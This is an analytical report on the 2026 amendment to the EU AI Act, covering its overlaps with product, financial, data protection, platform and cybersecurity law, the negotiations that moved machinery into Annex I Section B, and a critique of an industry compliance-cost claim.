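Because of the grace period, some people will lose protection for much longer than the sixteen-month delay. Under the original dates, an Annex III system that went on sale between August 2026 and December 2027 would have had to comply from the start. Now it has to comply only if its design changes significantly or it is intended for public authorities.

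Other critics think the amendment changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's real problems are overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. On this view, the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give the EU more time. This is largely right for the provider of a CV-screening tool, which will face nearly the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026. It is less convincing for manufacturers, because the amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, and for small companies, because more of them can now meet some of the quality management rules in a simplified way. It is also hard to judge whether the remaining demands are excessive, because no provider has had to meet them yet.

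The extra time is useful only if the standards are ready before it ends. The recitals call on the Commission to have support for companies ready in time, but if it fails, nothing happens automatically, and another postponement would need another amendment. If that amendment took as long as the last one, the Commission would have to propose it by about the end of March 2027, when it may still be unclear whether the standards on bias and data will be ready. The Commission could also write common specifications or issue guidance, which would help providers without further delaying people's protection under the Act.

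## How the Act fits with existing sector laws

EU law covered lifts, cars and bank loans long before it covered AI. The legislators chose four different arrangements for how the AI Act works alongside these laws.

| Other law | Examples | What happens to the AI Act's high-risk duties | Who mainly supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product laws in Annex I, Section A | Medical devices, toys, lifts | They apply directly, within the product law's own assessment | Product authorities and notified bodies |
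| Product laws in Annex I, Section B | Cars, aircraft, trains | They apply only through the sector's own rules | Vehicle, aviation and rail authorities |
| Financial services law | Credit scoring, life and health insurance | They apply directly, but existing governance rules cover some of them | Financial supervisors |
| Data protection, platform and cybersecurity law | A bank's customer data, a social network's chatbot | They apply in parallel, with special rules for some overlaps | The authorities under each law |

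### When AI in a product is high-risk

An AI system in a product is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets both of these conditions:

- It is a safety component of a product that an Annex I law covers, or it is such a product itself.
- The product needs a third-party conformity assessment, so somebody other than the manufacturer has to check it before sale.

The second condition is based on earlier decisions about which products are dangerous enough to need an outside check. The AI's complexity is irrelevant, so a simple model in a lift's brakes can be high-risk, while a far more advanced one is not if the manufacturer may always assess the product alone.

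Section A now contains eleven product laws. They cover medical devices, in vitro diagnostic tests, toys, lifts, recreational boats, cableways, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances, protective equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres.

The conditions concern physical safety, not fundamental rights. A talking doll that builds a profile of a child is not high-risk for that reason alone. But if AI in the doll meets both conditions, it has to satisfy all the high-risk requirements, including the requirement to check for discriminatory bias. Its provider also cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3), which lets providers of Annex III systems argue that their system poses no significant risk.

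### What counts as a safety component

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure would endanger property or people's health and safety. An AI system that monitors gas concentrations in an explosive environment qualifies, but one that recommends music in a connected toy does not. Both examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), as cited by datalawgy.

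Some product laws have their own definitions of "safety component". The lifts directive, for instance, lists items such as devices for locking landing doors. But under the draft guidelines, only the AI Act's definition matters for classifying an AI system as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*.

The original Act did not define a "safety function". According to the recitals to the 2026 amendment, this made it hard for providers to classify their systems and could lead to too many being classified as high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The amendment also added three rules to Article 6.

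Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. One example is a program that predicts where passengers are waiting and sends a lift there in advance, since a failure would only make people wait longer.

Article 6(1b) limits that exclusion. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component even if its purpose is convenience. If the lift program also controlled how precisely the lift stops at each floor, the exclusion would not apply, because a fault could make passengers trip.

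Under **Article 6(1c)**, an outside assessment does not count towards the second condition in Article 6(1) if the product needs it solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference. For example, a wireless speaker might contain AI that stops its battery from overheating, but need an outside assessment only because it could disturb other radio signals. The AI would not be high-risk, even though it is a safety component.

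The new definition is narrower, but probably not by much. Providers decide what a component is for, so they could be tempted to describe a safety feature as a convenience. The failure test would still cover it, because the test depends on what happens when the component fails, not on how the provider describes it. The original definition already contained that test, so most of the excluded systems, such as the music recommender, were hardly high-risk before.

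The clearest change concerns property. The definition in Article 3(14) covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. For example, AI that reduces a motorboat's fuel consumption and could ruin the engine without hurting anyone might have been a safety component under the original definition. On a literal reading of the amended Act, Article 6(1a) excludes it and Article 6(1b) does not bring it back.

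### One assessment under the product law

Under Article 43(3), a manufacturer of a Section A product follows the conformity assessment procedure in the product law. This single assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data, logging and human oversight, and the assessor examines the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The same rule applies if a Section A product also has a use listed in Annex III. For example, medical software that prioritises emergency patients goes through the medical device procedure, although its provider could otherwise have done the assessment alone.

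Three further provisions allow manufacturers to merge the paperwork. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows them in the amended text:

- Article 8(2) lets them include the Act's testing, reporting and documentation in the files and procedures that the product law already requires.
- Article 9(10) lets them combine the Act's risk management with risk management under other EU laws.
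- Article 17(3) lets them add the Act's quality management rules to an existing quality management system.

Manufacturers can avoid duplication by merging documents, but they must still address AI-specific risks. If an existing risk file lacks an analysis of bias or unpredictable behaviour, the manufacturer has to add one. According to the recitals, the Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them". How far that is true depends on what each product law already requires in practice. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the Act with the product laws.

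Products that manufacturers can choose to assess themselves pose a harder problem. Toy makers, for example, can do so if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the safety requirements. The 2026 amendment keeps this option for products with high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements. Under the same paragraph, manufacturers need not choose a third-party assessment "only because" a product contains high-risk AI. However, most of the AI Act standards do not exist yet. If they are late, a toy maker will have to use a notified body because its product contains high-risk AI.

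Notified bodies will also need time to prepare. The amendment allows those that already assess Section A products to assess the AI as well, if they have passed the relevant checks on their independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, this temporary power lasts for 18 months from July 2026, so it ends about six months before the rules for these products start to apply in August 2028. It helps manufacturers that want an early assessment more than those that wait until the rules apply.

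### Diagnostic imaging software

Suppose a German company sells software that marks suspected tumours on chest scans for a radiologist to review.

1. **Is it a safety component or a product?** It is a product, because software intended for diagnosis is itself a medical device. The narrower definition of a safety component therefore makes no difference to it.
2. **Does it need a third-party assessment?** Yes. Medical devices in class IIa and above need a notified body, according to MedDeviceGuide's *EU AI Act high risk classification guidelines medical device guide*, and software that informs a diagnosis is normally in class IIa or higher. The software will be high-risk from 2 August 2028.
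3. **Combine the files.** The company already has a risk file, technical documentation and a quality management system for the device. It adds what the AI Act requires, such as an analysis of whether the software misses more tumours in women or on images from older scanners.
4. **Go through the assessment.** One notified body checks the software against both laws. It can inspect the training and test data where necessary and, if other methods are not enough, the trained model. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the company must retrain the software before applying again.
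5. **Sell it.** The company signs one declaration of conformity for both laws and applies one CE marking.
6. **Monitor it.** If a missed tumour seriously harms a patient, the company reports this under the medical device rules. The AI Act requires a separate report only for breaches of rules protecting fundamental rights.

The hospital has the usual duties of a deployer, such as following the instructions. But it does not have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, and patients have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because both rules cover only Annex III systems. Article 86 can therefore entitle someone refused a loan to an explanation, but not a patient whose cancer the software missed. The patient would have to rely on data protection law, medical law or the doctor's professional duties.

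MedDeviceGuide describes all devices in class IIa and above that incorporate AI as automatically high-risk. That is right for diagnostic software but too broad for AI components. For example, a program in a scanner that only predicts when to order spare parts is not a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone. According to a commentator in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the draft guidelines leave many such cases unsettled because they do not specify device types.

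### Cars, aircraft and other Section B products

Section B covers cars, motorcycles, tractors, trains, ship equipment, aviation and, since July 2026, machinery. In most of these sectors, public authorities or specialised bodies approve products against detailed technical rules, many of them negotiated between countries. A separate AI assessment could conflict with that process.

The legislators therefore kept nearly all of the Act away from high-risk AI in these products. Under Article 2(2), only the following provisions apply:

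- Article 6(1), which classifies the AI
- Article 60a, which allows member states to permit testing in real-world conditions
- Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend the sector laws.

The rules on regulatory sandboxes will also apply once a sector law has integrated the Act's requirements.

The amendments to the sector laws are short and mostly alike. They oblige the Commission to take into account the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act when it adopts detailed rules for AI safety components under each law. *Article 108* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the version for civil aviation, which the 2026 amendment extended to seven more articles of the aviation regulation.

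This duty binds the Commission, not manufacturers. It leaves the Commission considerable freedom, because the Commission must take the requirements into account but need not copy them. It could decide that an existing aviation test already covers robustness, or that logging should work differently in an aircraft. It does not have to act until it next adopts rules on the subject.

Integration is at an early stage. Articles 102 to 110 have applied only since 27 July 2026, and the recitals of that month still describe integration as something that will happen "in due course". Machinery is the only part of Section B with a deadline, in August 2028. The Act does not guarantee that manufacturers in the other Section B sectors will face equivalent requirements by the time makers of toys and medical devices do.

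Article 60a shows that the arrangement is incomplete. Member states can allow manufacturers to test AI on public roads or railways for compliance with Articles 8 to 15, although these articles do not apply directly to that AI. The member state must first adopt a framework for such tests and notify the Commission. Each manufacturer must then agree a testing plan with the competent authority.

### A car's driver-assistance system

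A lane-keeping system uses a camera to track road markings and steers the car back when it drifts. It is meant to prevent accidents, and a wrong steering movement could cause one, so it probably falls outside the user assistance that Article 6(1a) excludes, even though it is called "driver assistance". datalawgy reports that the Commission's draft treats lane assistance as a safety component.

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of car, an approval authority must certify that it meets EU vehicle rules. If this type approval counts as the third-party assessment in Article 6(1), the car's lane-keeping system will be high-risk from August 2028. Even then, the manufacturer will not have the high-risk duties that the Act places on providers of Annex III systems, and will continue to follow the vehicle rules.

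The AI Act's requirements can apply to the lane-keeping system only if the Commission writes them into those rules. Article 109, reproduced on the website *EU AI Act*, amends Article 11 of the vehicle safety regulation to require that they be taken into account. Article 11 covers automated vehicles, which can drive for periods without constant supervision. Lane-keeping that needs an attentive driver fits better under the general type-approval regulation, to which the AI Act adds a similar duty.

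The difference matters if the vehicle rules cover a system's test results but not its training data. For example, an approval test might check whether an automatic braking system stops for a dummy pedestrian. Article 10 of the AI Act would also require the manufacturer to examine whether the training images included enough wheelchair users. Type approval has an advantage too, because a track test can reveal faults that a review of documents would miss.

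Other AI in the same car can remain under the Act. A voice assistant that answers questions about restaurants is not a safety component, so Article 2(2) does not exclude it. Its provider therefore has more duties under the Act than the provider of the AI that steers the car, and must make clear to drivers that they are talking to a machine.

### Banks and insurers

Credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance are Annex III uses, so the Act's high-risk requirements will apply directly to banks and insurers from December 2027. But financial institutions already have to follow detailed rules on internal governance, and the legislators allowed them to meet some of the new duties by complying with those rules.

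Under Article 17(4), a financial institution that provides a high-risk AI system meets most of its quality management duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. It still needs the AI Act's risk management system, monitoring after sale and procedures for reporting serious incidents. Under Article 26(5), the Act treats a financial institution that deploys a high-risk system as having met its duty to monitor the system if it complies with those governance rules.

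A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system can use its existing lines of responsibility, audit procedures and record-keeping to meet some of the Act's requirements. It must still meet its other duties as provider and deployer, including those on data quality and human oversight. A software company that sells the same system to banks usually cannot do this, because financial governance rules do not apply to it.

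The Act also relies on existing supervisors. Under Article 74(6), the authority that supervises a financial institution normally also enforces the Act there, if the AI system is directly connected with financial services. A bank's financial supervisor therefore oversees its credit scoring, while a different authority may oversee its recruitment software. The 2026 amendment kept this arrangement when it gave the AI Office more powers over AI systems.

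In 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which works to make bank supervision consistent across the EU, compared the Act with banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, the EBA described in a letter to the Commission how financial law already addresses key requirements of the Act.

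The EBA's comparison is good evidence that a bank can obey both sets of rules at once, but weaker evidence that banking law already protects borrowers as the AI Act is meant to. Much of banking law aims to keep banks solvent. A scoring model can satisfy a bank's risk managers by predicting defaults well, yet rely on data that unfairly disadvantage one group of applicants. Consumer credit law protects applicants more directly, for example by giving them a right to human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically.

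The EBA's comparison also covers only legal texts, not what banks do in practice. Linklaters reports that the European Central Bank found only a few examples of firms effectively applying their data management standards to AI models and adapting them to what those models require. If that is typical, banks have more work to do to meet Article 10 than the comparison might suggest.

### Data protection law

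The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in full whenever an AI system processes personal data, except where the AI Act makes exceptions for detecting bias and for certain public-interest projects in sandboxes. An employer that uses a CV-ranking tool is therefore usually both a deployer under the Act and a "controller", the party responsible for the data, under the GDPR.

Impact assessments are the most obvious overlap. A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk for people. An insurer that uses AI to price health policies will often need both this assessment and the fundamental rights assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act. Many of the questions are the same, and Article 27(4) lets the insurer reuse the relevant parts of the data protection assessment.

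This reduces the writing but leaves two different tests. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, point out that "high risk" means different things in the two laws. Under the GDPR, it depends on how likely and severe the harm would be in the particular case, while under the AI Act it mostly depends on whether the system belongs to a listed category. A shop that tracks customers' movements on a large scale may therefore need a data protection assessment even if its software is not high-risk under the Act.

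Updates to an AI system create another difficulty. Graux and colleagues describe a public employer that assesses a recruitment system under both laws before using it. The provider later changes the system substantially and has to repeat its conformity assessment. It is less clear when the employer must repeat its own two assessments, especially if it cannot see what has changed. Having every employer repeat them would duplicate a lot of work and may lead to different conclusions, but the assessments soon become outdated if no employer does.

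Graux and colleagues also argue that companies may be unable to honour requests to delete personal data, because the data may be embedded in a model or kept in logs that the AI Act requires. They are probably right about models, since it can be very hard to remove the influence of one person's data from a trained system. The conflict over logs is smaller than they suggest, because the GDPR does not make a company erase data that another EU law requires it to keep.

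### Platform law

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services such as social networks and marketplaces. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the strictest duties. Every year, they must assess the systemic risks of their services, for example to elections or public health. They must also reduce these risks and pay for independent audits.

If a very large social network builds a chatbot into its app, the chatbot can come under both the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act. The legislators tried to avoid two investigations of the same risks. According to the recitals to the 2026 amendment, the "first point of entry" for examining such a system is the platform's risk assessment, risk reduction and audit under the DSA. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards whether the company has broken the AI Act. Authorities should take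 earlier fines for the same conduct into account. They may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

That last rule protects companies but could slow enforcement. If a DSA investigation found evidence that the chatbot manipulates vulnerable users, the AI Office might have to request the same documents again.

A similar rule covers general-purpose models inside very large platforms. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a company has met the corresponding duties for its model if it manages risks under the DSA, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. In an October 2025 study, Graux and colleagues expected few real overlaps, mainly because recommendation systems and search engines are generally not high-risk under the AI Act. They considered it possible, but less common, for a company to provide a general-purpose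 model and a very large platform within a single service. Their expectation of few overlaps becomes less reliable as companies build more AI into their platforms.

Deepfakes fall under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). The AI Act requires the provider of an image generator to mark its output, while the DSA requires very large platforms to reduce the risks from deceptive images, for instance by labelling them. When the generator and the platform belong to different companies, the platform's software must be able to read the generator's mark, so each company's compliance depends partly on the other's technology.

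### Cybersecurity law

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for nearly all products with digital elements, from smart doorbells to accounting software. It applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems start to apply. Article 15 of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be secure, so without a special rule many providers would have to prove their systems' security twice.

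The Cyber Resilience Act solves most of this problem in Article 12, and the 2026 amendment repeated the solution in Article 42(3) of the AI Act. A high-risk system is deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements under three conditions:

- The product meets the essential security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.
- The manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet them too.
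- The declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The third condition means that a provider cannot rely only on ordinary security measures such as encryption and regular updates, because these do not show that a CV-ranking tool can resist someone who plants misleading examples in its training data. The rule covers only cybersecurity, so the provider still has to prove that the tool is accurate and robust. The rule does not apply to the diagnostic imaging software, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

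Incident reporting has no equally clear solution. The NIS2 Directive requires important organisations in sectors such as energy, banking and health to report significant cybersecurity incidents. Suppose hackers break into a hospital, steal patient records and tamper with an AI system in a way that harms a patient. The hospital may have to notify a cybersecurity authority under NIS2 and a data protection authority under the GDPR, and inform the AI system's provider under the AI Act. The provider may then have to file its own report. Graux and colleagues note that the deadlines differ and the authorities may too. The AI Act does not mention NIS2, and they think the legislators should have dealt with this overlap more directly.

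### How serious the overlaps are

Graux and colleagues conclude that each digital law is well targeted on its own, but that together the laws create significant complexity. They found few outright contradictions. The burden comes mainly from similar duties with different definitions, deadlines and authorities, and it is heaviest for small companies, which are less likely to have specialised lawyers. The conclusion is plausible, but it is based on an analysis of legal texts, not on measured costs. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, so the researchers could not observe any company complying with them alongside the other laws.

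The existing solutions also differ in how much they help. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), another study for Parliament, distinguishes administrative simplification from more substantive changes to the law. The cross-references between impact assessments are administrative, since the insurer still has to answer every question in both. The cybersecurity rule goes further because proof under one law counts as proof under another. This was possible because both laws address much the same question about a product's security. The GDPR and the AI Act address different questions about risk, so a similar rule for impact assessments could leave out something that one of them protects.

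Much therefore depends on whether authorities interpret the laws consistently. Some have begun to compare their rules, and the DMA High-Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* maps how several EU laws interact on AI. The group brings together regulators under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. It can promote a consistent approach but cannot impose one, so an employer that receives conflicting advice on its recruitment software from a data protection authority and a market surveillance authority may still need a court to decide.

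## The 2026 dispute over taking products out of the Act

In March 2026 the European Parliament proposed to resolve the overlap between the AI Act and product law by deleting Section A of Annex I and moving all twelve laws then in it to Section B. The high-risk requirements would then have applied through each sector's own rules. Toys, lifts, medical devices and machinery would have joined cars and aircraft, which were already in Section B. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment had not included this change, and the dispute over it delayed the whole package.

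Two parliamentary committees voted on the proposal on 18 March, and the full Parliament confirmed its negotiating position about a week later. Conventus Law reports the result as 569 votes to 45. The margin is poor evidence of support for the change to Annex I, because members voted on a whole package that also postponed the high-risk rules.

### The case for moving every product

Nearly 50 trade associations had asked for the transfer in a letter of 12 March, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). DIGITALEUROPE represents technology companies, and the other signatories included MedTech Europe and the Federation of German Industries. They argued that makers of machinery, medical technology and radio equipment already follow strict safety rules, and would now have to prove compliance with both those rules and the AI Act. They said overlapping documents and assessments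 could delay certification. They wanted the authorities that already oversee each sector to oversee its AI too.

The idea had powerful support in Germany. Chancellor Friedrich Merz backed easier rules for industrial AI because sectoral law already covers many of the products, according to Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Siemens called for an end to "double regulation". The German machinery association VDMA used the same phrase and blamed the Act for delaying industry's use of AI, PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* reports.

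A lift maker with a question about its AI would indeed need to consult only one law and one authority, which would already know about lifts. But the complaint about double assessment is exaggerated, because under Article 43(3) manufacturers faced one longer assessment, not two. The letter also did not show that product laws cover problems specific to AI, such as biased training data. If they do not, moving a law to Section B removes protection against those problems until legislators amend that law.

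### The Council's refusal and counter-offer

The member states rejected the full transfer. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note of 17 April for the governments' ambassadors in Brussels, describes it as a "radical change" with no support in the Council. According to the note, the change would largely exempt the sectors concerned from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future", make supervision inconsistent, fragment the law and reduce legal certainty across sectors.

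The concern about exempting toys and medical devices was well founded. If they had been exempted on the same terms as cars and aircraft, the Commission would have had no deadline for introducing equivalent rules, which could have taken years.

Whether a transfer reduces legal certainty depends on the company. A manufacturer that makes only lifts might find one law clearer than two, but a supplier whose camera software goes into lifts, toys and medical devices could have to follow three sets of AI rules.

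The claim that nobody in the Council supported the change is also hard to reconcile with Merz's position, since Germany is a member. Some governments had at least suggested compromises. Cyprus, which chaired the Council at the time, turned these into a package of five changes and asked the other governments how much further they would go if Parliament rejected it. Option A added nothing to the package, while options B to D each added something.

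| Offer in April 2026 | What became law in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Package: limit the Act's duties where a sector law has similar AI requirements | Article 2(13) |
| Package: guidelines on combining procedures under both laws | The Commission must publish them by 1 August 2027 |
| Package: a narrower definition of "safety component" | Articles 3(14), 6(1a) and 6(1b) |
| Package: risk management need not cover risks that the AI does not affect | No amendment to Article 9 |
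| Package: manufacturers keep their choice of assessment procedure | Article 43(3), with conditions |
| Option B: standards that connect the Act with sector laws | Article 40(2) |
| Option C: clarify which risks count, especially for machinery and radio equipment | Article 6(1c) |
| Option D: option C, plus moving some laws to Section B | Machinery only |

The final law therefore combines options B and D and contains nearly everything the Council had considered offering. Parliament still obtained only one of the twelve transfers it wanted.

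### How the talks failed on 28 April

The negotiators met in Strasbourg on 28 April and gave up after 12 hours, early the next morning. Bracy and The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) both quote a Cypriot official confirming that no agreement had been possible. The two sides had already agreed on new dates for the high-risk rules, as IAPP's *AI Act Omnibus* notes. Annex I was the main obstacle, but they also disagreed about details of the ban on nudification apps, according to Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026).

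Parliament was divided. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right European People's Party, one of the members in charge of the file, said the Council had to show it was serious about cutting bureaucracy. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the original Act, warned that a full transfer would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics" and wanted to look for alternatives. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens accused the German members of Kokalari's party of siding with the far right.

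Laura Caroli, who had advised Benifei on the original Act, feared that the dispute would undermine the work on technical standards. Her concern was reasonable, because if every sector wrote its own AI requirements, fewer companies would use the common standards that JTC 21 has been drafting since 2021, and experts would have less reason to finish them.

The dispute also threatened providers of recruitment and credit-scoring systems, which had no stake in it. The postponement was part of the same bill, so they would have lost it if the talks had failed for good. The industry letter had asked the EU to pass the postponement separately, as it had done for sustainability reporting in 2025, when Parliament approved a delay within weeks of the proposal. A separate bill would have protected these companies, but it would also have removed the deadline that pushed both sides to compromise on Annex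 I.

### Machinery moves to Section B

On the night of 6 to 7 May, the negotiators agreed to move the Machinery Regulation to Section B and leave the other eleven laws in Section A. Most of the AI Act therefore no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machines such as industrial robots and forklift trucks.

To replace it, the Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which lists the health and safety requirements for machines and has nothing to do with Annex III of the AI Act. The new requirements must reflect these parts of the AI Act:

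- Articles 8 to 15, on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy
- Article 17, on quality management
- Article 19, on keeping logs
- Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

The Commission does this through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules for other products start. Parliament or the Council can block an act within two months, or four if either asks for more time.

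This obligation is much firmer than the one for cars and aircraft because it has a deadline and a list of what to include. It largely answers the Council's objection that a transferred sector would be exempt for years. But the legislators provided no fallback if the Commission is late, in which case machines with AI would have to meet only the existing machinery requirements from August 2028.

The legislators justified the transfer by citing the "specific nature of machinery", a need for simpler rules and possible overlaps between the two laws. They did not explain why this reasoning applies to forklift trucks but not to lifts, which are also machines in the everyday sense and whose makers face similar overlaps. Political bargaining is a more likely explanation for the difference. The machinery law was the only one named in the Council's note as a candidate for transfer, and the German machinery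 industry had campaigned for a change.

### A forklift's anti-collision system before and after

Suppose an Italian company makes forklift trucks with an AI system that detects people through cameras and brakes before the truck hits them. The system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent accidents. The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning. If this system is one of them, it is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, both before and after the 2026 amendment. The table compares how the system is regulated now with how it would have been regulated if machinery had stayed in Section A.

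| | If machinery had stayed in Section A | After the move to Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements on data, logs and oversight | Directly from the AI Act | From the Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added them |
| Assessment | Machinery procedure, including the AI Act's requirements | Machinery procedure only |
| Standards that give a presumption of conformity | AI Act standards | AI Act standards until machinery has its own |
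| Start date | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028, if the Commission is on time |
| Duties of the warehouse that uses the truck | Article 26 of the AI Act | None under the AI Act for this system |

The manufacturer's engineers may notice little difference. If the Commission carries over Article 10 faithfully, they will still have to check whether the training images include people crouching, wearing dark clothes or using a wheelchair. They can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, so the delays at JTC 21 affect them as much as before.

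It is less certain how well rules on discrimination will carry over, because the Commission has to write them as "health and safety requirements". In this example, a system that overlooks wheelchair users is both dangerous and discriminatory. A warehouse robot that reliably avoids everyone but keeps stopping for people with a particular gait might treat some workers unfairly without endangering them. The Commission must take the AI Act's objectives into account, including protecting fundamental rights, but it has to fit them into a law about machine safety.

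The change is clearer for the warehouse workers. If machinery had stayed in Section A, Article 26 would have required their employer to inform them before using the anti-collision system and to assign competent staff to oversee it. That article no longer applies to the system, and the Commission does not have to copy it into the Machinery Regulation. Workplace safety law still protects the workers, but they lose these rights. The debate about double regulation was mostly about manufacturers, so this effect on workers received little attention.

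The manufacturer may also remain partly subject to the AI Act. If the truck also uses AI to rate its drivers' performance for the employer, that use falls under Annex III. The Act's requirements will apply to it directly from December 2027, eight months before the new machinery rules start.

### Switching off duplicate duties for other products

Makers of the products that stayed in Section A got a smaller concession. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit individual duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act if a product law already provides equal or better protection. The limits must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI systems benefit, which duties it limits, how far and on what conditions.

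For example, the manufacturer of the diagnostic imaging software from the previous section already needs a quality management system under medical device law, so the Commission might decide that parts of Article 17 add nothing. Switching off Article 10 would be much harder to justify, unless device law had equally specific rules on checking training data for bias. The mechanism does not cover the hospital's duties under Article 26 or the manufacturer's monitoring after sale under Article 72, so any duplication there will remain unless the guidelines due in August 2027 help to reduce it.

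The Council's note had proposed making the exemptions through implementing acts, but the text in the Official Journal of the European Union requires delegated acts. Parliament can veto delegated acts but not implementing acts, which the Commission adopts under the supervision of officials from the member states. Members of Parliament who fear that the Commission will weaken the Act therefore have a way to stop it, but they can only accept or reject each delegated act as a whole.

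The procedure also takes time, because Parliament and the Council have three months to object to an act under Article 2(13), and either can extend this to six. If the Commission adopts an act on the last permitted day, manufacturers may not know until February 2028 which duties will apply to them that August. Many will have to start preparing for the full requirements before February, so some of the savings could come too late.

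It is also unclear how many of the AI Act's duties could be switched off. One recital of the amendment implies that product laws can contain requirements equivalent to the Act's, while another states that the Act does not duplicate them. Both can be true, because the overlap differs between duties. General duties, such as keeping documents and assigning responsibilities, overlap with product law much more than duties specific to AI do. Article 2(13) is therefore more likely to reduce paperwork than to change how manufacturers build and test their AI.

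### Does the move save a small firm €600,000?

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release about the deal, claimed that moving machinery to Section B saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicated compliance costs in the first year.

The press release cites a German study as its source. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations that develop or use AI, from start-ups to companies with 4,000 employees. Their findings on costs do not include a figure of €600,000. They report the following estimates:

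- about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the managers' time
- more than €200,000 for certification, according to one medical technology company
- €200,000–300,000 a year at companies that make legal software.

The industry letter of March helps explain the €600,000 figure. It starts from the Commission's original impact assessment, which estimated a small company's initial costs at €319,000. According to a footnote, the higher figure includes costs that this estimate did not fully capture, namely compliance staff, outside certification and managers' time. The associations may have added €100,000 for staff and €200,000 for certification to the €319,000, which gives €619,000. If so, they may have counted some costs twice, because the Commission's estimate already covered part of the same work.

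More seriously, the figure changed meaning between March and May. The letter gave €600,000 as the initial cost of complying with the AI Act, but the press release presented it as the cost of duplication that the deal removed. Machinery makers will still have to do most of the work, because they will have to meet equivalent AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. They save only the extra cost of dealing with two laws instead of one.

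The figure is also based on a company that has to build almost everything from scratch. An opinion piece, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, applies it to a firm with 50 workers and adds as much as €150,000 for each later year. Many machinery makers already have a quality management system and staff who handle safety rules. The manufacturers that Kilian and colleagues interviewed expected the AI standards to fit closely with ISO 9001, a widely used quality management standard, though they worried about documenting AI decisions on fast production lines. The study also found that companies in regulated sectors seemed better prepared than others.

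The Commission's 2021 estimate for a single high-risk system was far lower, at 6–10% of the investment, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The €600,000 is the cost of setting up a whole compliance operation, and neither figure measures duplication.

DIGITALEUROPE has an interest in the outcome because it represents companies that would bear the costs. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and is on the board of the German AI Association. Jäck works for a policy institute linked to the investment firm General Catalyst. Stricter rules could bring a testing company more customers but cost the association's members money, so it is unclear which way these ties might have influenced the study. The interviewees estimated future costs under standards that did not yet exist, and some had a reason to estimate high.

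After the April talks failed, DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, used an even larger figure. According to Bracy, she saw another chance to avoid up to €31 billion in "unnecessary compliance costs". This matches the Center for Data Innovation's estimate for the entire Act. If her figure comes from that estimate, it also includes compliance costs for recruitment tools, credit scoring and other Annex III uses, which moving product laws would not affect.

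Moving machinery probably saves manufacturers some money, because they will have fewer legal texts to compare. But €600,000 is almost certainly too high for a typical small firm. A proper estimate would compare the cost of the same machine under both sets of rules, which is impossible until the Commission has written the new requirements.

### Medical devices may be next

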